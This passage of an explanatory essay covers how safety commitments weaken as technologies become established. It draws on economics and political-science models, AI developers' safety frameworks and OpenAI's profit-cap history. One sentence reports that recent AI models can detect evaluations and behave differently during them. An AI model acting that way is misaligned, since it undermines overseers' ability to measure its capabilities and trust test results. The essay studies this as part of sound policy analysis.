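# How safety commitments erode when a new technology becomes established

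## What a safety commitment is and how it can weaken

A safety commitment is a public promise to limit, test, delay or stop the use of a technology to prevent harm. Governments write these promises into laws and treaties, and companies and scientists make them in policy documents, open letters and speeches. In the 1970s, molecular biologists agreed to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is spliced together from different organisms. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, now promise to test those models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

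Many such promises change after a few years. The change is a justified revision if the promisor has learned that the danger is smaller than people feared, or that a cheaper protection works as well. It is erosion if the promise loses content, force or performance although nobody has shown that the danger has fallen. The two can look identical from outside, because in either case the company or government may announce that it has learned something and publish a weaker version.

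Timing makes the problem worse, because people tend to make these promises while a technology is new and have to keep them after a great deal has come to depend on it.

### How a technology becomes established

A technological order is the set of technologies, firms, infrastructure and rules around which an economy or a military organises itself. A transition is the period in which one order replaces another. The economist Carlota Perez, in *Finance and Technical Change*, divides the spread of each major technology into two periods of twenty to thirty years, installation and deployment. During installation, new entrepreneurs and their financiers compete with an older order that existing equipment, habits and laws favour. This period usually ends with a financial bubble, as with the canals in the 1790s and the railways in the 1840s. Deployment follows the crash and a recession of uncertain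 length. Large producing firms then take the lead from the financiers, and suppliers, trained workers and regulations now fit the technology. Products that suit the new order spread easily, as washing machines and freezers did once most homes had electricity, while others struggle to find a market. *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (Perez, 2009) describes how the logic of the new technology in time becomes common sense that nobody questions.

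A company that promises restraint during the installation period gives up a speculative profit. If it keeps the same promise during the deployment period, it disappoints customers, suppliers and perhaps a military, who by then depend on the product.

Restraint need not give way as a technology becomes established. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, Perez (2012) describes governments standing aside during installation, then returning after the crash to regulate finance and shape markets, so the years in which a technology settles in can also be years of heavier regulation. Five revolutions since 1771 are few cases to generalise from, and she calls one of them, the age of steel and electricity, peculiar. AI also fits her timeline awkwardly, because in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025) she counts it as the latest addition to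 the information revolution, which she dates from the microprocessor of 1971. Her two periods are more useful for explaining how dependence on a technology builds up than for predicting when it will.

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power, called this growing resistance to change "momentum". *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) quotes his description of a mass of machines, companies, agencies, professional societies and schools with a "perceptible rate of growth or velocity". The mass also includes the specialised skills that engineers and designers have acquired by then (Understanding Society, *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, 2020). *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) gives the example of Elmer Sperry, an inventor of the gyrocompass, who often had to create a new firm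 along with a new device because he seldom found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested skill and capital. Growing systems also absorb parts of their surroundings. *Momentum*, an essay from Simon Fraser University, mentions large companies that buy up their suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. A safety commitment that relied on an independent supplier or union to monitor compliance could lose that independent monitoring as a result.

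Hughes thought only something on the scale of a war could break a large system's momentum. Sovacool and colleagues are less fatalistic. They cite Richard Hirsh's work on how regulation and social movements, combined with technical change, can alter a system's course, and they count American streetcars and British coal among the large systems that declined.

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. They often lack one or the other. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. By the time the damage was obvious,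 control had "become costly and slow", in Collingridge's words.

Many safety commitments are attempts to get round this dilemma. The promisor admits that it does not know whether a danger will appear and commits early, while doing so is easy, to a particular response if it does. But it still bears the expense of that response late, when the technology has customers. Collingridge's own remedy was corrigibility, or preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense. Croy objects that nobody in 1908 could have put a price on monitoring air pollution, so nobody could have known how much corrigibility to aim for. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark because ignorance comes in degrees. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the petrol car in 1908.

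Regulators have historically done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a pattern of lag and catch-up, as when millions of polluting cars were on the road before the cleanup began. Regulators did well where the cause of harm was familiar, even if the machine was new, and where engineers could build precaution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation and nuclear power. They had more trouble with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which is a fair description of general-purpose AI. The article concedes that catching up counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

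### What stands behind a promise

The AI commitments concern models, which companies produce by training a system on very large amounts of data. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Deploying a model means giving users access to it. Around training and deployment, developers run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, and compare the results with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, which range from security around the weights to measures that stop users from misusing the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

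Some commitments are backed by more accountability than others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which accountability requires that outsiders be able to observe the conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences.

A bare pledge is a statement in a speech or joint declaration, backed only by the speaker's reputation. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish protocols for dealing with severe risks, and four more joined later. Such a protocol, called a safety framework, is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's framework, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. METR counted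 twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025. Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Both are pause commitments, which are promises to stop if the required safeguards are not ready. All twelve frameworks also included provisions for updating the policy. Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its framework, which they cannot do with a vague pledge, but the company still writes the framework, interprets it and decides when to amend it.

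A statute makes a commitment enforceable by the state. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, although each company still chooses its own thresholds. Other statutes give officials more power. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices before sale and can recall them or withdraw their authorisation, and Rost rates its accountability as strong. In a treaty, states bind one another. Reciprocity and sometimes inspectors, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, help hold them to it, but a state can usually leave if it wants to.

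These four kinds are not ranked from weak to strong, since a treaty without inspectors may well bind less than a framework whose author has a reputation to lose. Rost's ratings are also one analyst's judgements of six cases. Rost warns that they cannot separate the effect of powerful AI from that of weak institutional design, because the companies themselves chose to make their commitments voluntary.

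### How rules weaken without repeal

Political scientists studying welfare states and other long-lived institutions developed terms for changes that attract little notice. Jacob Hacker showed in 2004 how American social programmes came to protect people less even though legislators had repealed little. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), sorted such changes into types, four of which are now standard. In displacement, a new rule replaces the old one. In layering, lawmakers keep the old rule but add new ones that change how it works. Drift happens when a rule stays the same while circumstances change, as when legislators never adjust a minimum wage for inflation. In conversion, people reinterpret the existing rule to serve a different purpose.

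Mahoney and Thelen expect the type of change to depend on whether opponents can block an amendment and how much discretion the rule leaves to those who apply it. Where opponents can block an amendment, they expect layering when discretion is low and drift when it is high. Where nobody can, they expect displacement when discretion is low and conversion when it is high. If the same pattern holds for AI, companies will rewrite or reinterpret their own frameworks, while statutes will more often stay in force but acquire exceptions or become outdated. This prediction is based on other fields and could be wrong.

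### Six ways to weaken one promise

Suppose a company promises, "We will not release a model above threshold T without safeguard S." T is the point at which the model gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. S is a filter that outside testers have tried and failed to get past. The company can weaken this promise in six ways.

| Form | The promise afterwards | What an outsider needs in order to notice |
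|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The sentence disappears. | A copy of the old text |
| Redefinition of T | The sentence is the same, but T now means that a novice could finish the weapon with no other help. | Both versions, and enough biology to compare them |
| Discretionary wording | "We will not release a model above T unless we judge its safeguards adequate." | The company's reasons for its judgement |
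| Competitor clause | "… unless a rival has released a comparable model without S." | Knowledge of the rival's safeguards |
| Exemption | "… except to selected business partners." | A list of who has access |
| Non-performance | The sentence is the same, but the company releases the model without S or never runs the test. | Test records, or an insider who talks |

Repeal is displacement without a replacement rule, and it is the easiest of the six to see. The competitor clause and the exemption are forms of layering. A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if rivals lack equivalent ones. It may look harmless for years because it has no effect until a rival releases a system without those safeguards. If every developer has such a clause, one such release can allow them all to lower their safeguards.

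A threshold can be redefined without any change to its wording. If T measured the help a novice gets from a model beyond whatever is already available, each new model on the market would raise the baseline, and later models would have to provide more help to reach T. OpenAI prevented this in its threshold for biological and chemical threats by fixing the baseline at the tools available in 2021. A weak test has a similar effect, because a model above T may pass for one below it. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluation, and Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and behave differently in it.

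Discretionary wording counts as weakening when it replaces something firmer, but it is not a defect in itself. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the understanding of AI risk is still at an early stage and needs flexibility, which is reasonable enough. The invented promise also has a gap from the start, because it covers only release, so the company could use a model above T internally without breaking it. OpenAI's framework covers that case at its highest threshold, "Critical", where it also requires safeguards during development.

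Non-performance resembles drift in that the text of a commitment stays the same while the protection it provides declines. But the cause is the conduct of the party that made it, so non-performance doesn't fit exactly into the political scientists' scheme.

### Telling erosion from justified revision

An observer who finds that a promise has changed can apply four tests. The most important is whether there was new evidence about the danger, or about what protects against it. A company has such evidence if it raises T after a trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine, but not if it merely says that its thinking has matured. Even real data should be read with caution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters's argument that when nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure pushes people towards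 the optimistic reading, and they overfish despite laws meant to prevent it. A company with a finished model and an ambiguous test result faces similar pressure to read the result optimistically.

The observer can then check whether the promisor stated the reason for the change in advance. The reason has to be specific, such as "We will raise T if two independent trials find no effect." A general right to update the policy is too loose, because accepting it would let every framework in METR's comparison pass automatically.

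The third test is timing. A change that comes just as compliance becomes difficult, for example when the model is ready and S is not, is only weak evidence of bad faith by itself. Collingridge's dilemma offers an innocent explanation, since people learn most about a danger as it comes close, which is also when acting on it is hardest. The timing is stronger evidence when people have learned nothing new about the danger.

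The last question is whether the promisor explained the change publicly. A good explanation shows the old and new wording side by side and gives reasons that an outsider can check. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot rule out erosion, although the lack of one does not prove it.

Only the question about evidence follows directly from the definition of erosion. The other three are circumstantial and can be misleading. A company that invokes a competitor clause it published years earlier has given advance notice, and it may explain its decision openly, but its rival's behaviour has not made the model any safer.

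The tests can't establish whether the original promise was sensible. If T was far too low, a company might drop the promise for purely commercial reasons and do no harm, and if T was too high, keeping the promise protects nobody. The tests also can't establish motives, since people inside one company may support the same amendment for different reasons. A company may fail to do what it promised without leaving any public trace. And because the tests apply only when a promise changes, they miss a promise whose wording stays the same while the danger grows beyond what it covers.

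## Formal models of why promises stop being kept

People can stop keeping a promise they made sincerely, even when nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Economists and political scientists have modeled how this happens, and their models differ mainly in their assumptions about rivals, penalties and shifts in power.

### Promises that are cheap to make and expensive to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best when it is announced but no longer looks best when it has to be carried out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. A government that doesn't want houses built there announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build,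 and the army engineers then build the dams. Patents raise a similar problem. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to cancel the patent.

Kydland and Prescott, whose work won them the Nobel Prize in economics in 2004, put the problem into two periods. Social welfare S depends on the government's policies, π₁ and π₂, and on what people decide in each period, x₁ and x₂. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the π₂ that they expect. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already fixed, and a government that chooses afresh sets

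∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan made in advance has an additional term on the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

People anticipate later policy, so it affects their earlier decisions. A government that decides period by period ignores this effect and ends up with a worse result, even by its own measure of welfare. For example, if a government is always free to choose a little more inflation in order to create jobs, people come to expect the inflation, and the government gets it without the jobs. This happens even though the government in the model takes the whole future into account, because by the second period people's expectations have already had their effect and it has no reason to consider them.

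A developer's promise to hold back unsafe models can follow the same course. The promise helps the company early, by attracting cautious engineers and perhaps persuading legislators to postpone a law. By the time a model is ready but its safeguard is not, the company has already received most of those benefits, and keeping the promise would mainly delay the release. Customers who expect the company to break its promise may also build businesses on its models, like the people who built on the flood plain, which makes withdrawing a model even harder.

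The result depends on the assumptions that people can partly foresee what the promisor will do and that the promisor is free to choose again. The simplest version leaves out learning, so a change of plan can never be justified by new information. Real promisors do learn, and an inflexible rule would stop them from acting on what they learn. Kydland and Prescott allow for this by letting rules specify different actions for different observable events.

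### What holds a promisor to its word

Suppose the promisor is free to choose again. Let G be its gain from breaking the promise, F the penalty, p the probability that someone detects the breach and imposes the penalty, and R the value of the reputation it would lose. A promisor that cares only about its own returns keeps the promise while

G < pF + R.

Growth in revenue can give a company reason to break a promise it would once have kept. In an invented example, a developer has promised not to release a model until a safeguard works, and the safeguard is eight weeks late. Breaking the promise would cost an expected $500 million, with $200 million from a 50 percent chance of a $400 million fine and $300 million from lost trust. If the model would earn $10 million a week, waiting costs $80 million, so the company waits. Some years later, the danger and the wording of the promise are the same,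 but the company has a model that would earn $1 billion a week. Waiting eight weeks now costs $8 billion, sixteen times the loss from breaking the promise. Breaking the promise becomes less expensive than waiting once the model would earn more than $62.5 million a week, or $3.25 billion a year.

The example assumes that the loss stays at $500 million while revenue grows a hundredfold. If fines and lost trust grew in proportion to revenue, a company that kept its promise when small would also keep it when large. To deter the larger company, the expected loss would have to exceed eight weeks of revenue, or about 15 percent of a year's. The example also treats delayed revenue as lost revenue. The delay costs far less if customers are willing to wait, and their willingness depends largely on whether they could go to a rival instead.

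Reputation is the weakest part of the condition, as English history illustrates. A credible commitment is a promise that the promisor will still have reason to keep when it falls due. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) traces how the English Crown became able to make one. The early Stuart kings used threats to obtain loans and repaid them when it suited them. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. His lenders then received no interest for several years and did not recover their principal until 1628.

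A ruler who hopes to borrow again has some reason to repay. North and Weingast argue that this reason fails when the ruler's survival is at stake, typically in an expensive war. A king who may lose his throne next year puts little value on being able to borrow in ten years.

After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the people who had money to lend. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan and gained the right to audit spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. He had reason to accept these limits, because Parliament in return voted him enough revenue to fight France, and because Parliament had already removed two of his predecessors. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

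That increase reflects the war as well as trust, since the war gave the government a reason to borrow far more. At first the government still paid 14 percent on its long-term loans, well within the 6 to 30 percent that the Crown had paid before the revolution. By the 1730s it was paying 3 percent on a debt about three times that of 1697, which is better evidence of trust.

A frontier developer that expects a rival to overtake it is in a similar position to a king at war, because a good reputation in ten years matters little to a company that doubts it will exist by then. If North and Weingast are right, such a company would keep a promise that it could change only with the consent of someone who has an interest in refusing.

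### Racing with other teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

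Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, but when μ is small, a team can win by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and it values winning by se more than letting someone else win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an additional risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

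s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least as large as en. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

Two bitter rivals, with μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each choose s = 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, s falls to 0.2 and the probability rises to 80 percent. If there are two teams and e = 0.5, both take full precautions.

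Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
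| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, knowing about capability makes the race more dangerous, because a team takes more risks when it knows it is weak or, if it leads, when it sees a rival close behind. This is a drawback of publishing evaluation results under safety frameworks, since the results also tell rivals how capable a developer's models are. But the teams in the model learn only about capability, and Armstrong and colleagues did not examine what would happen if a team could check its rivals' precautions and relax when it found them adequate.

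Teams in the model cannot make binding promises. If every team pledged s = 1 in the cases above where the equilibrium is less than full safety, at least one would gain by breaking its pledge. The model has no penalty for doing so and no second race in which a bad reputation would matter. The result also depends on the winner taking everything. In the AI industry, several developers earn money at the same time and release one AI system after another, so a company that falls a few weeks behind loses less than a losing team does in the model. The only drawback of safety in the model is lost speed, so a team without rivals would have no reason to skimp on it.

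### Pledges with and without sanctions

Promises appear in a group of models from evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes the basic race, in which a developer either always follows safety precautions or never does. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds the option of a pledge.

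In the basic race, a careful developer pays for precautions and works at speed 1, while a careless one skips them and works at a higher speed v. The first to finish wins a large prize, which developers share if they tie, but a careless winner has probability d of losing everything in a disaster. When the prize is much larger than all other income, two developers have a higher combined payoff if both are careful, provided d is above 1 − 1/v. But developers who copy whoever is more successful end up careful only if d is above 1 − 1/(3v). If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent, and when d is between them, developers end up careless even though both would do better if both were careful.

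The lower threshold is somewhat questionable because Han and colleagues measure the collective good by the developers' own payoffs, and a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. This is why careless development is socially desirable in their model when the chance of disaster is 30 percent. If harm to everyone else counted, carelessness would be acceptable over a smaller range of risks, or perhaps none.

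In the version with pledges, two developers can agree before the race to take precautions. The agreement holds only if both join, and a developer that joins and then cheats faces a sanction that slows it down. A developer that declines to join can take risks without punishment. Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would prevail in a population of 100 developers. When a disaster was unlikely, developers that openly took risks did best. When it was very likely, developers took precautions without needing a pledge. Toward the lower end of the intermediate range, the most successful developers pledged, kept their word and punished cheats.

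These successful developers were careful only with a partner who had also pledged, and raced against anyone who had not. Assurance contracts, which bind each signatory only once enough others have signed, use a similar condition. A competitor clause can weaken an existing promise, but the model suggests that a condition about rivals can keep developers careful if both sides agree to it from the start.

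The sanctions in these calculations are severe. In the main case, they slow a cheat from speed 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of an honest developer. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. Without sanctions, a pledge would favour cheats over open risk-takers. A developer who pledged and then cheated could race against a partner who had slowed down to be careful, but the same partner would also race if the developer took risks openly.

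An outside institution can punish broken pledges in the partner's place with similar results, although a sanction half as large works less well. Han and colleagues compare this with punishing every developer who takes risks, whether or not they pledged, which suppresses useful innovation when the danger is low. They present pledges as a partial way around Collingridge's dilemma, because a regulator can enforce a pledge without first knowing how dangerous the technology is. However, their punisher needs to see what a developer did, and outsiders often cannot.

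They also point out that a vaccine company cannot collect its prize until the authorities have approved the product, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy without approval. Requiring approval before sale reduces G in the earlier condition, because a company that skips the tests cannot sell its product.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) also reports that the conflict between private and collective interest shrinks when some developers have many more connections and much more influence than others. It is unclear how this applies to AI, since there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, too few to resemble either a population of 100 imitators or a large network.

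### When power shifts before the promise falls due

These race models cover rivals but leave out the people a promise protects, who may have some power over the promisor when it makes the promise and much less when it has to keep it. Robert Powell studied this situation in the case of war in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He asks why two states that know each other's strength would fight at all, since fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over and there is always some division that both would prefer to war. His answer is that a state whose power is growing cannot bind itself to respect the division later.

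He assumes that two parties are dividing a stream of benefits over many periods and cannot commit themselves to future divisions. Either of them can use force to lock in an expected share of the whole stream, at the price of destroying some of it. The amount that each can lock in changes over time. Let B be the present value of the stream, which yields 1 in each period, and let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit in the next period. Party 1 is weak now and expects to be strong soon. M₁ and M₂ are the amounts that the parties can lock in now, and M₁′ is what party 1 will be able to lock in next period. To prevent an attack, party 1 can hand over the whole of this period's benefit and promise some of the future. But it can't credibly promise to live on less than M₁′ from the next period onwards, because by then it could take that much by force. The most it can offer is therefore

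1 + δ(B − M₁′).

If this is less than M₂, party 2 attacks while it still has the advantage. Rearranged, the condition for an attack is

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the parties would save by not fighting.

In a hypothetical example, δ is 0.9, so the stream is worth 10. Party 1 can lock in 2 today and party 2 can lock in 6, so a fight would waste 2. If party 1 will be able to lock in 8 next year, the most it can offer today is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 2.8. Party 2 fights, because fighting gets it 6. If the parties' interests are the same but the shift is smaller, so that party 1 will be able to lock in only 3 next year, its best offer today is 7.3 and a deal is possible.

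Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson had already used similar reasoning in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) to explain why European elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century. They argue that an elite facing unrest could promise to redistribute income, but nothing guaranteed that it would keep paying once the unrest had passed. Extending the vote was more convincing because it changed who would set taxes in later years. In later work, they describe political institutions generally as a way of regulating who will hold power in the future (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006).

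The problem also arises when the poor are in power. Powell (2004) describes this case from Acemoglu and Robinson's model in *The Inefficient Use of Power*. A severe downturn gives the rich a chance to stage a coup. The poor would gladly promise years of low taxes to prevent it, but once the economy recovers and the threat disappears, they no longer have a reason to keep taxes low. Because the rich expect this, they stage the coup.

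Powell also describes a model by Rui de Figueiredo in which a party that is in office, but expects to be out of it most of the time, protects its policies with procedures that are hard to undo. The party would prefer flexible rules if it could trust its opponents to leave them alone. De Figueiredo found some support for this in how American state legislatures adopted the line-item veto.

Historians and economists dispute how much of the extension of the vote this argument explains. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, accept that a latent threat of violence helped in Britain, but doubt that the danger of revolution alone was serious enough to persuade the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson also corrected one of the propositions in their original article. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice*, a 2020 comment, continues the technical discussion.

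A safety promise has the structure Powell describes if the promisor expects to become much more powerful before it has to keep the promise. Early in a transition, a developer needs investors, staff and the goodwill of legislators, but it needs them much less once others depend on its technology. People who understand this have reason to insist on laws or control rights early, even clumsy ones, because they may not be able to get them later. The developer will see such demands as premature.

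The analogy is loose, though, because each party in Powell's model acts as a single unit and can foresee the shift in power, while the public is dispersed and may not foresee it. The public may therefore accept a promise that a state in the model would refuse.

### OpenAI's profit cap and its promise to stop competing

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and made two unusual promises about what it would do if powerful AI was close. In one of these, in its 2018 Charter, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

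The other promise limited profits. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment, and capped the returns of first-round investors at 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which kept control of the company. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to OpenAI's *Form 990* (2019), a tax filing, the purpose was to rapidly increase investment in computing power and talent, with checks and balances to protect the mission. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company would not license a technology if doing so went against the mission.

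The cap was a promise to redistribute money and did not restrict the technology, so it is a safety commitment only in a broad sense. But it is close to what Acemoglu and Robinson had in mind, since OpenAI would have to keep the promise only after becoming extremely successful. Han and colleagues discuss a related proposal, the Windfall Clause, under which developers would agree in advance to share enormous profits with society. They note that it would need considerable legal arrangements.

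In 2019 OpenAI's profit cap cost investors little. TechCrunch noted that someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after earning $1 billion, and reported worries that OpenAI would become like any other AI start-up. The cap mattered more as OpenAI grew. Investors valued the company at $300 billion in early 2025. At that price, a stake bought at a $3 billion valuation would have reached a hundredfold return, if new shares had not diluted it. OpenAI had also reportedly loosened the cap. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press articles saying that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. Compounded at that rate, the cap would double in about four years.

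In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company would replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary stock. That October, OpenAI reorganised the business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds shares in it and appoints its directors. A check by Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* (2026) confirmed the date of the reorganisation and the Foundation's shareholding, but could not confirm from its source that the profit cap had been removed.

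Altman said that a cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but made less sense with many strong companies in the field. OpenAI had also said that it needed far more capital than it once expected, and that investors wanted conventional shares. In place of excess profits that might never have come, the Foundation got something more certain, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion.

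The critics included former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers. Their open letter of April 2025, *Not For Private Gain*, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop an earlier version of the plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control. They argued that the nonprofit's control and the profit cap existed to stop commercial pressure from overriding the mission, and that such pressure was therefore no reason to remove them.

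OpenAI's explanation fits the race models, because the company says that rivals changed what it could promise. The critics' account is closer to Powell's model, in which the party that made the promise becomes strong enough to renegotiate it. Both explanations lead to a weaker promise, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which is right, and we can't learn from either model what the directors were thinking. A justified revision would require evidence that the danger had fallen, and neither of OpenAI's reasons provides it.

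What happened to the two parts of the 2019 structure is more informative. In May 2025, after discussions with the two attorneys general, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Nonprofit control, which outsiders had defended most strongly, therefore survived in some form, while the cap apparently did not. This roughly fits North and Weingast's argument, but one case proves little, and the attorneys general could also have objected to ending the cap.

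Formal control may also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Acemoglu and Robinson's remedy of transferring formal power works only if those who receive it can use it.

The Charter's clause would be harder still to enforce. It would have OpenAI merge its efforts with a rival's, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model reduces both the number of teams and the enmity between them. But the clause would take effect just when success seemed closest. The Charter suggests one typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to success, and no outsider has an obvious right to insist that OpenAI comply.

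### What happens when the rivals disappear

If racing weakens commitments, a developer without rivals should find them easy to keep. But commitments could also weaken when competition disappears, because a dominant company may lose hardly any customers when it breaks a promise, unlike one with many competitors. WhatsApp's promise of privacy, which weakened after Facebook bought the service, may be an example.

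North and Weingast mention a medieval parallel from work by John Veitch. Medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts, but several repudiated them once a second, more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants had begun lending on a larger scale. The parallel is about dependence rather than monopoly as such, because the king stopped needing his earlier lenders when competition among lenders increased. A developer may likewise stop depending on its customers' goodwill because they have nowhere else to go, or on one investor's because others are waiting.

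Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can make a race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, their formulas give a 3 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Under the earlier condition, G < pF + R, dominance could make a company either more or less likely to keep its promise. If the invented developer that would earn $1 billion a week no longer has rivals, its customers have to wait for the model, so it collects the $8 billion eight weeks late instead of losing it. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, the delay costs about $123 million, so the company has much less to gain by breaking its promise than before. But it may also have less to lose, because its customers have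 nowhere else to go. The company still waits if the total loss from breaking its promise falls from $500 million to $200 million, but it releases the model without waiting if that loss falls to $50 million.

The race account assumes that customers would leave during a delay, while the dominance account assumes that they would leave over a broken promise if the developer were not dominant. Anthropic's argument that one developer's restraint achieves little while others press ahead relies on the race account. The timing of changes to commitments can help distinguish the two accounts. If racing is the main cause, commitments should weaken soon after a rival releases a comparable model. If dominance is the main cause, they should weaken after a rival merges or drops out, or once customers can no longer easily switch.

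## Four historical cases of restraints dropped or relaxed

According to the formal models, a promise may weaken because a rival pulls ahead, because the party that made it becomes strong enough to renegotiate, or because that party's customers can no longer leave. Historical records can help show which of these mattered in a particular case. The cases here concern submarine warfare, nuclear testing, genetic engineering and the privacy of a messaging service.

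### Submarines and merchant ships, 1930 to 1941

By long custom, a warship in wartime could stop and search a merchant ship and in some circumstances sink it, but only after bringing the people on board to safety. German submarines broke these "cruiser rules" in the First World War, and the United States entered the war over their attacks. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the naval powers agreed that the rules applied to submarines too. Under the treaty's text, reproduced in Hansard (1935), the record of debates in the British Parliament, lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another ship was close enough, given the weather, to make them safe. A submarine could sink a merchant ship without first bringing the people on board to safety only if the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted.

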